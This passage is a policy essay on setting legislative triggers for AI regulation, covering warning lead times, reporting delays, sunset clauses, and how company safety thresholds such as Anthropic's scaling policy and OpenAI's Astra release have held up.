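Suppose officials decide that no company should use a model capable of 1,000-hour tasks without approval, and that an approval system takes nine months to set up. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete doubles 2.5 times in those nine months. The trigger for setting up the system must therefore be 177 hours, about 18% of the danger level. Public models can now complete 27-hour tasks, so they would reach 177 hours in about September 2027 and 1,000 hours in June 2028.

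Nine months is optimistic, because it assumes that officials see the indicator as soon as it changes. If they rely on quarterly reports with month-old data, they may learn of the change four months late. If the companies' internal models are also three months ahead of the public models that outsiders test, the danger arrives three months earlier than outsiders would estimate.

| Delays included | Total | Trigger as share of danger level | Trigger | Date at the current pace |
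|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response only | 9 months | 18% | 177 hours | September 2027 |
| Plus slow reporting | 13 months | 8% | 82 hours | May 2027 |
| Plus hidden internal models | 16 months | 5% | 46 hours | February 2027 |

Each month of delay lowers the threshold at which the government must act by about 18%. Monthly reports on internal models could remove several months of delay, which would let the government wait for a much clearer signal before acting.

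The formula also assumes steady growth, which is least likely in the fast future. If AI sped up its own development and the doubling time fell to 2.5 months, a trigger at 18% would give just over six months' warning instead of nine. Measuring the horizon too low by a factor of 2.3 would shorten the warning by another four months. A cautious government would set the trigger below 18% and have to accept more false alarms.

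### False alarms and expiry dates

In 1976 the US government feared a swine flu epidemic and vaccinated about 45 million people. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme in December after reports linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disorder. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. The government could have produced and stored the vaccine, then waited to see whether the disease spread.

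An AI trigger can separate the two decisions in the same way. An early trigger would start the rule-writing and hiring, which take up most of the nine months in the example. Fifty specialists at $250,000 a year would cost less than $10 million over those nine months, so a false alarm at this stage would be cheap. A second trigger, much closer to the danger level, would start the restrictions.

False alarms at that second stage are expensive, but an expiry date, or sunset clause, limits the cost. Suppose the approval system costs the economy $1 billion a month and has a net benefit of $100 billion if the danger is real. If Congress needs two years to repeal it, a false alarm costs $24 billion, and officials should act only if they think the danger is at least 19% likely. If the system lapses after six months unless renewed, a false alarm costs $6 billion and the threshold falls to 6%. A sunset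 clause therefore lets a government act on weaker evidence, which is useful when the best evidence comes late. It also gives companies that oppose a rule less reason to fight it.

But a rule with an expiry date can lapse while people still need it. The US programme for securing chemical plants against terrorists expired in July 2023 because Congress failed to renew it, although the threat remained. Congress can also make temporary rules permanent, as it did in 2006 with 14 of the 16 surveillance powers that the Patriot Act of 2001 had set to expire. A better design would continue the restriction while at least two of the indicators stayed above their thresholds and end it otherwise, and Congress could vote to override either result.

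### Why governments put this off

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Even the Thames Barrier, now seen as a model of foresight, was a response to a 1953 flood that killed 307 people in England, and it took almost 30 years to come into operation.

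Preparing for AI requires many agencies to cooperate. In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that it is also less satisfying than restricting AI companies, because restrictions put the burden on those who create the risk and the president can often impose them alone. They think this explains why governments neglect resilience until an emergency makes drastic measures look attractive.

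Triggers avoid some of this difficulty, because sceptics can accept a strict rule for later and people who expect rapid AI progress can accept a lenient one today. Agreement is easiest while nobody knows which company will cross the threshold first, so now is a better time to write triggers than when a company has a model ready to launch.

### When a trigger binds

The most serious objection to triggers is that people ignore or rewrite them once they become burdensome. Anthropic's experience supports this. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, recounts that the company's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of if-then commitments, including one to pause development if it couldn't make a model safe enough. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced these commitments with regular risk reports and public goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. Karnofsky, who had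 joined the company, worked on the change.

Anthropic (2026) describes problems with the company's thresholds that anyone designing a trigger should take seriously. The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but they moved slowly. Some of the later safeguards might have been impossible for one company to achieve alone.

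These are better reasons to change the triggers than to have none. New triggers could use thresholds that a quick test can settle and responses that don't require one company to make sacrifices alone. A company that must pause when it declares a threshold crossed also has a reason not to declare it, even if its staff are sincere. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Frequent revision keeps a policy current but gives outsiders little to rely on. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change its threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but also to act on an obvious danger that its rules had missed.

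OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is evidence on the other side, because a risk threshold clearly affected what the company did. In August it slowed Astra's release because it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities, and introduced new safety practices (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). About three weeks later it announced that Astra had reached the critical level and that it would release the model broadly anyway, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). However, OpenAI itself decided both whether Astra had reached the threshold and how to respond.

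Governments rewrite their triggers too. The Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act of 1985 ordered automatic spending cuts whenever the US budget deficit exceeded a yearly target. Congress relaxed the targets in 1987, when they began to require painful cuts, and abandoned them in 1990. The Act also gave the Comptroller General the power to determine the cuts. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in 1986 because Congress can remove the Comptroller General. An American AI trigger should therefore let an executive official, such as the director of CAISI, decide whether its conditions have been met, subject to court review.

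Stock exchanges have a trigger that people obey. When the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, and nobody rewrote the rule to keep a favoured company trading. The threshold is unambiguous, the pause is short and automatic, and it applies to every competitor at once.

No AI indicator is as clear as a share index, but a legislature can copy the rest of the design. The first response could be brief and bind every leading developer. It could start automatically unless the responsible official published reasons for blocking it within a week. The law could also delay any loosening of the threshold for six months, so that nobody could change it in time to help a model already waiting for release.
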